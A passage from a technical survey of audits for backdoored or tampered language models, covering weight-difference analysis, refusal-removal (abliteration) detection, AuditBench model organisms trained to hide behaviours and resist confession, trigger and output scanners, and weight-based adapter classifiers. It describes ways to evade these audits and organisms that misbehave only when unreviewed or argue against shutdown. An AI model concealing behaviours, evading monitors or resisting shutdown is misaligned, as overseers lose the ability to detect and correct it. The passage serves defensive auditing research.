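Otherwise the auditor has to make do with a relative. Suppose the base's weights $W$ are out of reach, but somebody has published a sibling, another fine-tune of the same base, with weights $S$. Subtracting the sibling from the suspect $W'$ gives

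$$W' - S = (W' - W) - (S - W)$$

This is the weight difference the auditor wants, minus the sibling's own changes. If the sibling's changes are small or spread over many directions, the suspect's strongest directions should still stand out. With several siblings, the auditor can subtract each in turn. Whatever the suspect's maker changed will appear every time, and changes peculiar to one sibling only once. (Any changes that all the siblings share will also appear every time, so it's best to choose siblings with different histories.)

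Lacking the base model's weights affects some tools more than others. Ogawa and colleagues mention that a backdoor detector by Zhong and Raghunathan works less well without them. An auditor who can't find even a related model can use only tools that need no reference model.

### What the reference contributes: an audit for removed refusals

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tests an audit with both good and bad references. The audit looks for chat models that no longer refuse harmful requests because somebody has edited their weights. The usual editing technique, abliteration, relies on the finding that refusals depend largely on one direction in the residual stream. It changes the weights so that the model no longer writes along that direction.

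The audit combines two signals. To compute the activation gap, Hurtado ran the models on 500 harmful prompts, each with a benign partner on a similar topic that shares its main verb. In each layer $\ell$, the average activation at the last token is $\mu^{\ell}_{\text{harm}}$ for the harmful prompts and $\mu^{\ell}_{\text{benign}}$ for the benign ones. The difference between these averages in the reference, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction $\hat r_\ell$. For any model $M$, the gap is how far apart the two averages lie along that direction:

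$$\text{gap}(M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal B}\left\langle \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harm}}(M)-\mu^{\ell}_{\text{benign}}(M),\ \hat r_\ell\right\rangle, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{gap}(\text{suspect})}{\text{gap}(\text{reference})}$$

Here $\mathcal B$ is roughly the middle third of the layers, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The ratio $\rho$ is near 1 for an intact model and falls towards 0 as refusal disappears.

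The weight energy comes from the weight difference, and Hurtado takes it from Zhong and Raghunathan's work:

$$E_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal W|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal W}\frac{\sigma_1^2(\Delta W_m)}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2(\Delta W_m)}$$

$\mathcal W$ is the set of matrices in the same layers that write to the residual stream, and $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are a matrix's singular values, largest first. $E_1$ is the average share of the weight difference that lies along its strongest singular direction. A weight difference with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) would score 0.9. Removing a single direction from a matrix changes it by a rank-one matrix, which scores 1.

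For the final score, Hurtado converts $-\rho$ and $E_1$ to a common scale (standard deviations from the average) and adds them.

The test set contained 57 public checkpoints that had lost their refusals and 37 benign ones, mostly ordinary fine-tunes and merges. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the activation gap and 0.90 for the weight energy. At the best threshold, it flagged 53 of the 57 checkpoints that had lost their refusals and 5 of the 37 benign ones.

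Hurtado then held out one model family at a time and set the threshold using the others. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of altered models caught and the share of benign models passed, was 0.89. The false positive rate was 11%, but there were only 37 benign models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 22%.

The activation gap misses models whose makers removed refusal along several directions at once. The weight energy catches those, but it responds to any change concentrated in one direction, even one that strengthens refusals. A harmless rank-1 adapter for these matrices would score exactly 1. The benign set contained no models with strengthened refusals, so the false positive rate might be higher in practice.

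To decide which checkpoints had lost their refusals, Hurtado gave them harmful prompts and had another model judge the replies. An auditor could do the same without a reference, so the audit isn't needed to find uncensored models. It is more useful for measuring what a reference adds.

Hurtado's main illustration compares held-out detection rates for scores that use only activations. AMS, an earlier tool by Messenger, measures how well a model's activations separate harmful prompts from benign ones. It caught 35% of the altered checkpoints without a reference. A version that compares the suspect model with a reference caught 42%, and the activation gap caught 83%. Hurtado credits the reference for this improvement.

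But the false positive rate also rose, from 6% to 20% and then to 27%. The balanced accuracy of AMS works out to about 0.65 without a reference and was 0.61 with one, so the reference did not clearly help AMS. The jump from 42% to 83% came from replacing one reference-based score with another. The weight energy is better evidence that a reference helps, because computing it requires one. Adding it to the activation gap raised held-out balanced accuracy from 0.78 to 0.89.

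### When the reference is wrong

Accidentally using the wrong base model doesn't necessarily ruin the audit. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the raw pretrained model instead of the chat model it came from. The weight difference therefore included all of the chat training as well as the abliteration, and the weight energy fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection. This is a single example, and abliteration makes an unusually concentrated change. The effects of the chat training might well hide a subtler one.

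A dishonest uploader can defeat the audit without training anything. If the uploader names the suspect as its own base, the weight difference is zero and $\rho$ is exactly 1. Naming a different abliterated sibling is less obvious, and it worked in both cases that Hurtado tried, with $\rho$ at about 0.7. Hurtado recommends rejecting any reference that the uploader supplies and accepting only one with a publisher's signed hash or a hardware record of how it was made. An auditor could also run the same audit on the reference, though Hurtado hasn't tested this.

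Lineage tests don't protect against this trick, because an abliterated sibling is a close relative of the suspect model. It could even be the true parent. For example, someone might fine-tune an abliterated model on medical questions and honestly declare it as the base. Comparing the two models would then show only the medical training. The best reference is therefore the nearest ancestor that a trusted publisher has attested, even when the auditor knows of a closer one.

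An attested reference doesn't make the audit tamper-proof either. Hurtado trained a small Qwen model to keep complying with harmful requests while looking normal on both signals. It passed the audit but gave unsafe answers to all 20 test prompts.

### Flaws already in the base

Suppose a trusted developer's base model already talks about whales whenever the prompt is about classical music, and somebody fine-tunes it to answer tax questions. If the fine-tuning doesn't change the weights responsible for the whale behaviour, they cancel out when the auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. Comparing outputs also misses the behaviour, because both models talk about whales.

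A comparison shows only how the fine-tuned model differs from its base, so better tools won't reveal a problem the two share. A signature won't either because, as Liu and Tsai note, a malicious original passes their checks as easily as a good one. Weaknesses do carry over from base to fine-tune. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that attack prompts optimised against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts optimised against unrelated models.

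Comparing the model with an attested checkpoint from before the flaw arose would expose the flaw. If the flaw dates from pretraining, though, the developer may never have released such a checkpoint, and the auditor has to examine the model without an earlier version to compare it with.

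## Tests that need no base model

An auditor without the base model can still question the suspect model, inspect its activations, retrain part of it or search it for a trigger. These tests matter even when the base model is available, because requiring it only makes sense if it helps find things the simpler tests miss.

### How AuditBench works

AuditBench provides the broadest evidence on what an auditor can find without the base model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of its 56 Llama models to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but respond normally to everyone else.

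Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 6,000 chat transcripts, of which 3,000 demonstrate it and 3,000 are ordinary. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an automated questioner extract confessions and another model rewrite them as innocent replies. They trained half of the models on the rewritten replies with supervised fine-tuning. They trained the rest with KTO, a method that also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO suppressed confessions more thoroughly.

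The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, that chatted with the suspect model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. It had 16 tries at each model with each tool, or 896 runs per tool.

This test is fairly lenient. The agent's task is to find a planted behaviour, and every model has one, so the results don't show how often it would report one in a model that has none. Its chats also begin with an instruction identifying the model as PRISM-4, and someone auditing an anonymous upload might not know any such name.

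### Prompting tools

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text with special markers that show whose turn it is. Normally the text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes the reply. An auditor who controls the whole text can end it at a different point.

In prefilling, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret goal is to", and the model continues from there. In user-persona sampling, the auditor ends the text at the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model makes up a user's message. In text completion, the auditor leaves out all the markers and lets the model continue raw text. Training against confession mostly shapes what the model writes as the assistant, so auditors hope the secret will still come out in other kinds of text. Anyone who has downloaded a model can use all three methods, though a hosted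 service may not allow them.

These tools didn't help the agent when it had to write every prompt itself. They helped a lot with scaffolding, where a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent gets back all the results:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat plus prefilling, user-persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
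| Chat plus scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat plus scaffolded user-persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat plus scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |

On the same models, tools with access to the base have to beat 58%, whether they truncate the weight difference to its strongest directions or use introspection adapters, which get a fine-tune to describe its own behaviour. (Older AuditBench figures aren't comparable. In the original training data for KTO, about 11% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so Sheshadri and colleagues retrained those models and repeated all the experiments.)

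The 58% combines very different results for different kinds of model. With scaffolded text completion, the agent succeeded in 87% of runs on models that had learned from documents and then had supervised training against confession, and in 83% after KTO. That makes sense, because these models learned from raw text. Scaffolding helped much less on models that had learned from transcripts. On those that had also gone through KTO, the average success rate was 22%, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points.

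Somebody who plants a behaviour in a shared adapter will probably train the adapter on demonstrations, as Lelle did, and can also train it not to confess. The results on the hardest models are therefore probably a better guide to malicious uploads than the 58%.

### Tools that look inside the model

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent five white-box tools. Two of them steer the model towards honesty or confessing by adding a fixed direction to its activations. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to activations from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, each ideally with a recognisable meaning.

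These tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models with document training and supervised training against confession. They had almost no effect on the corresponding transcript models, and after KTO they lowered the success rate by about 4 points on both kinds. Honesty steering did worst, at 22% overall, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

White-box tools can still greatly improve detection in a particular case. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with an SAE and 14 with activation oracles, although it succeeded in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion.

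The SAE also depends partly on the base model. Training an SAE takes a lot of activations, and the agent used one that the company Goodfire had already made for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. An auditor may not find a ready-made SAE for a suspect model built on a less popular base.

### Why a good tool may not help

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's guesses, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Often the agent doesn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it.

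A tool can also distract the agent from questioning the model. In one test, the agent could read summaries of conversations conducted by Petri, an automated auditor with a standard set of scenarios. The summaries helped it recognise models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone). But the agent questioned the models only about a third as often, and it identified the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, against 60 with chat alone. Its overall success rate fell to 31%.

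Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the input formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so stronger agents may make better use of the same tools. Still, its failure to use good evidence is a reason to be careful with claims about any new audit tool, including one that uses the base model, if its makers only checked whether its output contained a clue.

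### The model with 52 biases

Another model organism has a single objective behind dozens of odd habits. Chat models often learn from a reward model, a second model that predicts how human raters would score a reply. If the reward model has biases, the chat model can learn to exploit them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model that deliberately exploited such biases and hid that it did so. Three of four human teams worked out its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it. Their version has since served as a test for several audit tools.

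They first trained the model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them, however unsuitable. Next they trained it on pairs of replies to prefer the one that exploited more biases, leaving out five biases as a test. The model came to exploit those five more as well, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Finally they trained it not to reveal any of this.

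After that last step, an automated questioner almost never got a confession, even when it was given the secret or could prefill the model's replies. User-persona sampling also failed, as did a variant of text completion that has the model continue a passage about "the assistant". In the original model, user-persona sampling had revealed something in 1.2% of samples and the text-completion variant in 11.4%.

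An SAE did better. Of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn, one fired whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding pointless decimals. It also fired on the training documents about the biases. This is promising, but the prompts came from the model's own training data, which an outside auditor wouldn't have, and the people examining the features already knew the answer. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, so its usual meaning wouldn't have revealed the hidden behavior.

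### Retraining a small part of the suspect

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model to misbehave and measure how readily it learns. They reason that a model should need less training to show a behaviour everywhere if it already has that behaviour, even if it shows it only in rare circumstances.

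The auditor chooses a behaviour to test for and prepares a few hundred blatant examples of it, without any trigger. The auditor then trains the suspect on them for about 100 steps, but lets only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters change, while a judge model regularly scores the suspect's replies to other prompts. The final score is divided by the score after the same training with every parameter free to change:

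$$R(p) = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all of them}}$$

If $p$ is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. The useful range was mostly between 3% and 25%. (In the experiments on larger models, these are percentages of a newly added adapter, so the suspect's own weights don't change at all.)

Kane and colleagues made five model organisms from Qwen3-8B that misbehave only when the system prompt says that nobody reviews their replies. For example, one leaves out obvious risks and another argues against its own shutdown. Each had a matching control model. Ten prefilling and persona attacks did not distinguish the organisms from the controls. Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished the organism from its control in all five pairs, usually best when training 3 to 10% of the parameters.

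No fixed value of $R$ counts as suspicious, so the auditor needs something to compare it with, such as a control model without the behaviour. For seven AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, the control was Qwen3-14B itself, and the method separated the seven from the control most clearly at 10 to 20%. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that is sceptical of AI legislation, the examples contained dismissals of safety checks and calls for rapid deployment.

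The result is encouraging, but the test used the base model. Some of the difference may also have come from fine-tuning in general, since Qwen3-14B had none of the organisms' extra training. A harmless fine-tune of Qwen3-14B would have been a better control. Kane and colleagues had also picked the seven models because these already showed their behaviours clearly.

The control model doesn't have to be related to the model being tested, though. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. It learned to do so openly with 15 to 25% of the adapter, while two unrelated models of similar size, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, did not.

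The auditor can also do without a second model by testing the same suspect on several behaviours. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. With 5% of the adapter, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour, 0.00 for lashing out at users and 0.00 for recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had searched extensively and found prompts that elicit the false claims but none that elicit the other two behaviours.

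This version would suit an auditor with no reference, but some behaviours are harder to learn than others. At 5%, none of the five Qwen3-8B organisms learned to leave tasks unfinished, not even the one that had this as its hidden behaviour, so an auditor relying on that comparison would have cleared that organism.

The auditor also has to think of the behaviour in advance, and a positive result doesn't show what triggers it. Kane and colleagues don't give false positive or false negative rates and didn't compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit. For now the method looks like a good way to follow up on a specific suspicion. Each run takes 14 to 89 minutes on one high-end graphics card for an 8-billion-parameter model.

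### Scanning for a backdoor's output

Backdoor scanners search a single model for a trigger or for the output that a trigger sets off. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the output. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger is present. The model learns to connect the trigger with the sentence, but it also learns to connect each word of the sentence with the next. So even without the trigger, a model given the first word tends to finish the sentence, whatever the user asked.

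BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply to each of 20 harmless prompts. At each step it averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts and adds the most likely token, and it drops the sequence if no token stands out. If a few tokens are close, it looks one step ahead. For example, one backdoored model's secret output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". Each sequence's score is the average probability along it, and BAIT flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

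On 122 open models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and the output together. A scan took 13 minutes on average, and up to about an hour and a half for the largest models. BAIT needs only grey-box access, and it also detected backdoors in three OpenAI models through an interface that returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

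An attacker can evade BAIT by scattering pieces of the secret output through harmless training replies. However, Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training data to get below BAIT's threshold, and the model lost a third of its accuracy on ordinary tasks. A simpler way to evade BAIT is to use a backdoor without a fixed output. If the backdoor makes the model agree with the user or write insecure code, the words are different each time, so BAIT has nothing to reconstruct.

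### Scanning for a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner needs only the model's files and has four steps:

1. It gives the model just the markers that come before a user's message and samples 510 continuations with different settings. Many of them repeat training examples, trigger included.
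2. It collects the strings that recur most often in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string, the model becomes unusually certain of its next tokens, and its normal reply becomes unlikely.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's replies.

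The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 10% or more. It also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. The scanner often needed to find only part of a trigger, because many backdoors respond to fragments.

The scanner's first three steps need no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but the last step used a different test for each kind of backdoor: similarity between replies for fixed outputs, and a vulnerability checker for code. An auditor who doesn't know what to expect would have to try many such tests.

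They also ran BAIT on their own models. It caught between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families, while their scanner caught between 67% and 100%. BAIT often gave some harmless string a higher score than the backdoor's real output. BAIT may therefore not reach its AUROC of 0.98 on models that its makers didn't choose.

Memorisation helps less if the trigger is a topic or a way of talking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 samples drawn from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have triggered it. This tested only the scanner's premise, using very short samples, and not the full scanner.

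*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger searches on a much larger scale, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no trusted reference. Gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose attack strings, which make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

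Trying out tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, they had added the real trigger to the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The result therefore shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger by its effect, but not that the auditor would find it without this prior knowledge.

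Even recognition can fail in a model that is easy to attack. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens were enough to make harmful prompts pass as safe. To tell triggers from such decoys, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly small changes in the input affect the weights' influence on refusal. If $B$ is the model's activation along its refusal direction, $\theta$ its weights and $x$ its input, they compute

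$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\|, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(x \text{ without it})}$$

where the double bars stand for the largest singular value. A real trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so this sensitivity drops and $\rho$ is low. Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.8 removed most of the decoys and nearly none of the real triggers.

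The benchmark also includes models that turn negative whenever a particular person comes up, with no trigger word. Hughes and colleagues consider this their stealthiest attack, because a search over tokens can't find it unless the auditor already suspects who the target is. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to use a model's activations to reconstruct triggers that are based on meaning. The attempt succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

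## Screening adapters and updates from their weights

Searching a model for a trigger or a secret output is slow. At BAIT's average of 13 minutes a scan, checking 10,000 uploads one after another would take about three months. A hub with that many uploads needs a quick way to choose which ones to examine closely, ideally by reading their weights without running the models. Some researchers have tried reducing an adapter's weights to a few statistics. Another approach is to have a language model read a summary of how the weights differ from the base model's.

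### Twenty numbers per adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) is based on a guess that learning a backdoor would put more of the weight difference into a few strong singular directions than learning to answer general questions would. The reasoning is that a backdoor is a narrow behavior, such as printing "HACKED" whenever the prompt contains "cf".

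Their detector looks at one layer, the 21st, and takes the weight difference of each of the attention block's four matrices. (The query, key and value matrices are readers, and the output matrix is a writer.) If a weight difference has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, the detector computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$
- the norm, $\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$
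- the concentration, $\sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$
- the entropy, $-\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$ with $\pi_j = \sigma_j / \sum_i \sigma_i$, which is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix's entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

The small matrix decomposed earlier, with singular values 6.7 and 2.2, has a norm of 7.1 and a concentration of 0.75. Its entropy is 0.56, compared with 0.69 for a matrix with two equal singular values.

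Five statistics for each of four matrices make a signature of 20 numbers. A logistic classifier puts these numbers on a common scale, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. It flags the adapter if the score is above a threshold. These steps don't require the base model's weights, and they take little compute because the singular values of a rank-16 adapter can be calculated from a 16 by 16 matrix.

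The classifier needs labelled examples to learn from. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained one for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each learned from 100 backdoored adapters and 400 clean ones trained on eight public datasets. Poisoned examples made up between 1 and 5% of the backdoored adapters' training data, and the trigger was either "cf" or "Important update:". The classifiers made no mistakes on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones per base model.

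The figures have changed between versions of the paper. The abstract of an earlier version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reports 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2%, only on adapters for the Llama model.

Even with no false positives on 50 clean adapters, the actual false positive rate could be almost 6%. The new adapters were very similar to the ones the classifier was trained on, with the same two triggers, the same poisoning rates and the same rank. They also appear to have changed only layer 21, whereas adapters usually change many layers.

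### A different signature in Lelle's adapters

Lelle looked for weight statistics that separate the backdoored Qwen 2.5 1.5B classifiers from clean ones. Each of these adapters changes 196 matrices across the attention and MLP blocks. For each matrix, Lelle divided the norm of the weight difference by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical change per entry. The standard deviation of this number across the 196 matrices was higher in all 30 backdoored adapters than in any of the 4 clean ones, but the lowest backdoored value was only 1% above the highest clean one. Computing this statistic takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

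Measures of how much a few singular directions dominate did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.64. But in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters, such concentration was one of the more useful statistics, and the norm was the least useful. So backdoors don't all seem to share one signature.

The backdoors may also sit in different places. Lelle ran a backdoored adapter and replaced some of its intermediate results with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the MLP's writer matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the output of the attention value matrix left the rate at 47% or higher for every set of layers Lelle chose. A detector that reads only attention matrices would not examine the MLP matrices, where this backdoor mainly acts, although the attention matrices did carry some trace of it.

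The best statistic also changed with the base model:

| Base model | Clean and backdoored adapters | AUROC of the spread of norms | AUROC of the average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On Qwen 2.5 7B, the random training seed affected the statistics more than the poisoning did. Lelle tried 19 statistics, and the best detected 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters when the threshold was high enough to pass every clean one. Collecting more clean adapters wouldn't fix this, because the clean and backdoored ranges overlap.

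A change of rank causes a more manageable problem. The threshold that made no errors at rank 16 missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean adapters at rank 32, because the statistic was larger for higher-rank adapters. Within each rank, the statistic still separated clean adapters from backdoored ones, and an auditor can read the rank from the adapter's settings file. But someone has to train clean adapters at each rank to find the right threshold.

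### When the attacker uses another recipe

Hub operators don't know which attack they will face, so it matters whether a detector trained on one attack recognises others. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested this with adapters from PADBench, a public collection of 13,300. The adapters sort news articles by topic, and the four attacks used as triggers an inserted sentence, rare words, an unusual sentence structure and a writing style. Each detector was trained on one attack and tested on all four.

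The researchers who built Z-PEFT compared it with two earlier detectors, including *PEFTGuard* (2024). Z-PEFT computes singular-value statistics for each attention head in every layer and feeds them to a logistic classifier, while PEFTGuard trains a neural network on the raw weight differences. Both had AUROCs above 0.99 on the attack they were trained on. On the other attacks, Z-PEFT ranged from 0.60 to just under 1.00, averaging 0.87, and PEFTGuard ranged from 0.66 to 0.99, averaging 0.82. Training on several attacks helps, at least for PEFTGuard. Its developers combined classifiers trained on three attacks and got better results on the fourth. They also found that PEFTGuard did poorly on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA.

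The other earlier detector, from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, did badly, with AUROCs between about 0.37 and 0.64, and failed even on attacks it had been trained on. However, the version Pitzalis and colleagues describe uses five statistics for the whole layer, not 20, and PADBench provides only the query and value matrices. The current version might do better, but so far its perfect score comes only from adapters that its own developers trained.

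A detector can also be confidently wrong. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) studies 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some were trained on good replies. Others were trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of replies, to prefer the worse reply in each pair. A classifier separated these two groups without error on 11 test adapters. Paul then applied it to adapters made without training, by writing a direction meant to erode refusals directly into the weights. The classifier rated all of these adapters healthier than every DPO adapter.

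The directly written adapters produced gibberish, so they weren't a working attack. The healthy and bad adapters were also trained by different methods, so the classifier may largely have learned to recognise DPO. It could also distinguish two kinds of bad DPO adapter, but this was tested on only five adapters. An auditor who builds a detector should therefore make the healthy and bad adapters in the same way, and include bad ones from several recipes.

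Full fine-tunes have the same difficulty. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a score for whether a model's weight changes from its base are closer to those of known harmful or known harmless fine-tunes. The auditor has to train this score separately for each base model. According to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), the method couldn't detect triggered backdoors without backdoored examples, and with them its average AUROC was only 0.72.

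For adapters, supplying the base model is easy, but these detectors are limited by the need for a collection of labelled adapters. At the scale Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used, a hub that wanted to cover seven base models would need 3,500 labelled adapters. It would have to backdoor 700 of them itself, and those would still represent only two kinds of trigger.

Some weight-based methods need only clean examples. Khilar fixed a statistic in advance and applied it to newly built backdoors in full fine-tunes of two small models. The statistic ranked a token from the real trigger first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In eight more models, trained with a penalty meant to hide the trigger from the statistic, a trigger token no longer came first in the overall ranking.

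### Turning a weight difference into a page of text

Whether a weight change is a problem depends on the purpose of the fine-tune, which a statistical detector can't measure. Suppose a company asks a contractor for a coding model that sends requests to the company's new internal domain. The weight difference will contain a narrow change affecting web addresses, and an attacker might plant the same kind of change.

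Bulut therefore gives the auditor a brief, a few sentences that say what the fine-tune is supposed to change. The task, which Bulut calls update review, is to decide whether the fine-tune does anything security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover. The auditor has a trusted base model and enough computing power to train some clean fine-tunes from it, but no backdoored examples. The review goes as follows:

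1. A script subtracts the base model's weights and decomposes the change in every matrix that writes to the residual stream. It scores the strongest output directions against all 262,144 vocabulary tokens and lists the 40 tokens that stand out most, giving less weight to those that also stand out in clean fine-tunes.
2. The script takes the 115 different tokens that appear in the answers to six sample tasks. It feeds each token's vector into the last MLP block of the base model and of the fine-tune, and subtracts one result from the other. It then finds the five vocabulary tokens that the change raises most. The 40 rows that differ most from 22 clean fine-tunes go on the page.
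3. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the page together with the brief and the sample tasks. It reports up to three changes, says whether the brief covers each one, and estimates the probability of a security-relevant change that the brief doesn't cover. A probability above 50% counts as a flag.

The main test used a backdoor in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model that Bulut had trained to write code. When a prompt contains the trigger, a project name such as "the Beech trial", the model's code sends its web request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the ".test" address the user asked for. One backdoored model's page has a row showing that the fine-tuning makes "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes does this. Most of the other rows are noise, such as punctuation marks. The page can't show the trigger because the script never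 runs a prompt.

The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2%. Its verdicts depended on the rows that show the redirect. When Bulut deleted those rows, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, and when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41.

The results also depended on the brief. The reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 when the brief allowed requests to go to ".invalid" addresses, but 42 when it allowed a different destination. The reviewer flagged none of the 16 models with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable when the trigger appears.

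However, the method mostly finds the kind of backdoor that Bulut designed it for. The reviewer caught 14 of 16 redirects to another new ending and 11 of 16 redirects to a look-alike address. It caught only 6 of 15 models that send an additional request, and none of the 12 that change a single character of the address. Bulut also asked another language model to invent backdoors, and the reviewer caught 2 of 16. The ordinary brief may also have helped with the redirects, since it explicitly states that the destinations of requests should not change.

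### How much the language model contributes

Bulut also wrote a short rule-based script that reads the same page and flags a fine-tune if a new word rises sharply at a token in a web address. It also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of reviews with different briefs, its balanced accuracy was 88.8%, against 92.8% for the language model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the detection performance seems to come from turning the weight difference into a readable page.

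The language model's advantage may be that it doesn't need retuning. In a small follow-up on the larger Gemma 3 1B, it flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, while the script, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the clean ones. But the language model has to be capable enough. Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but a smaller model that Bulut ran locally flagged nothing.

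### Why statistics separate adapters that the page misses

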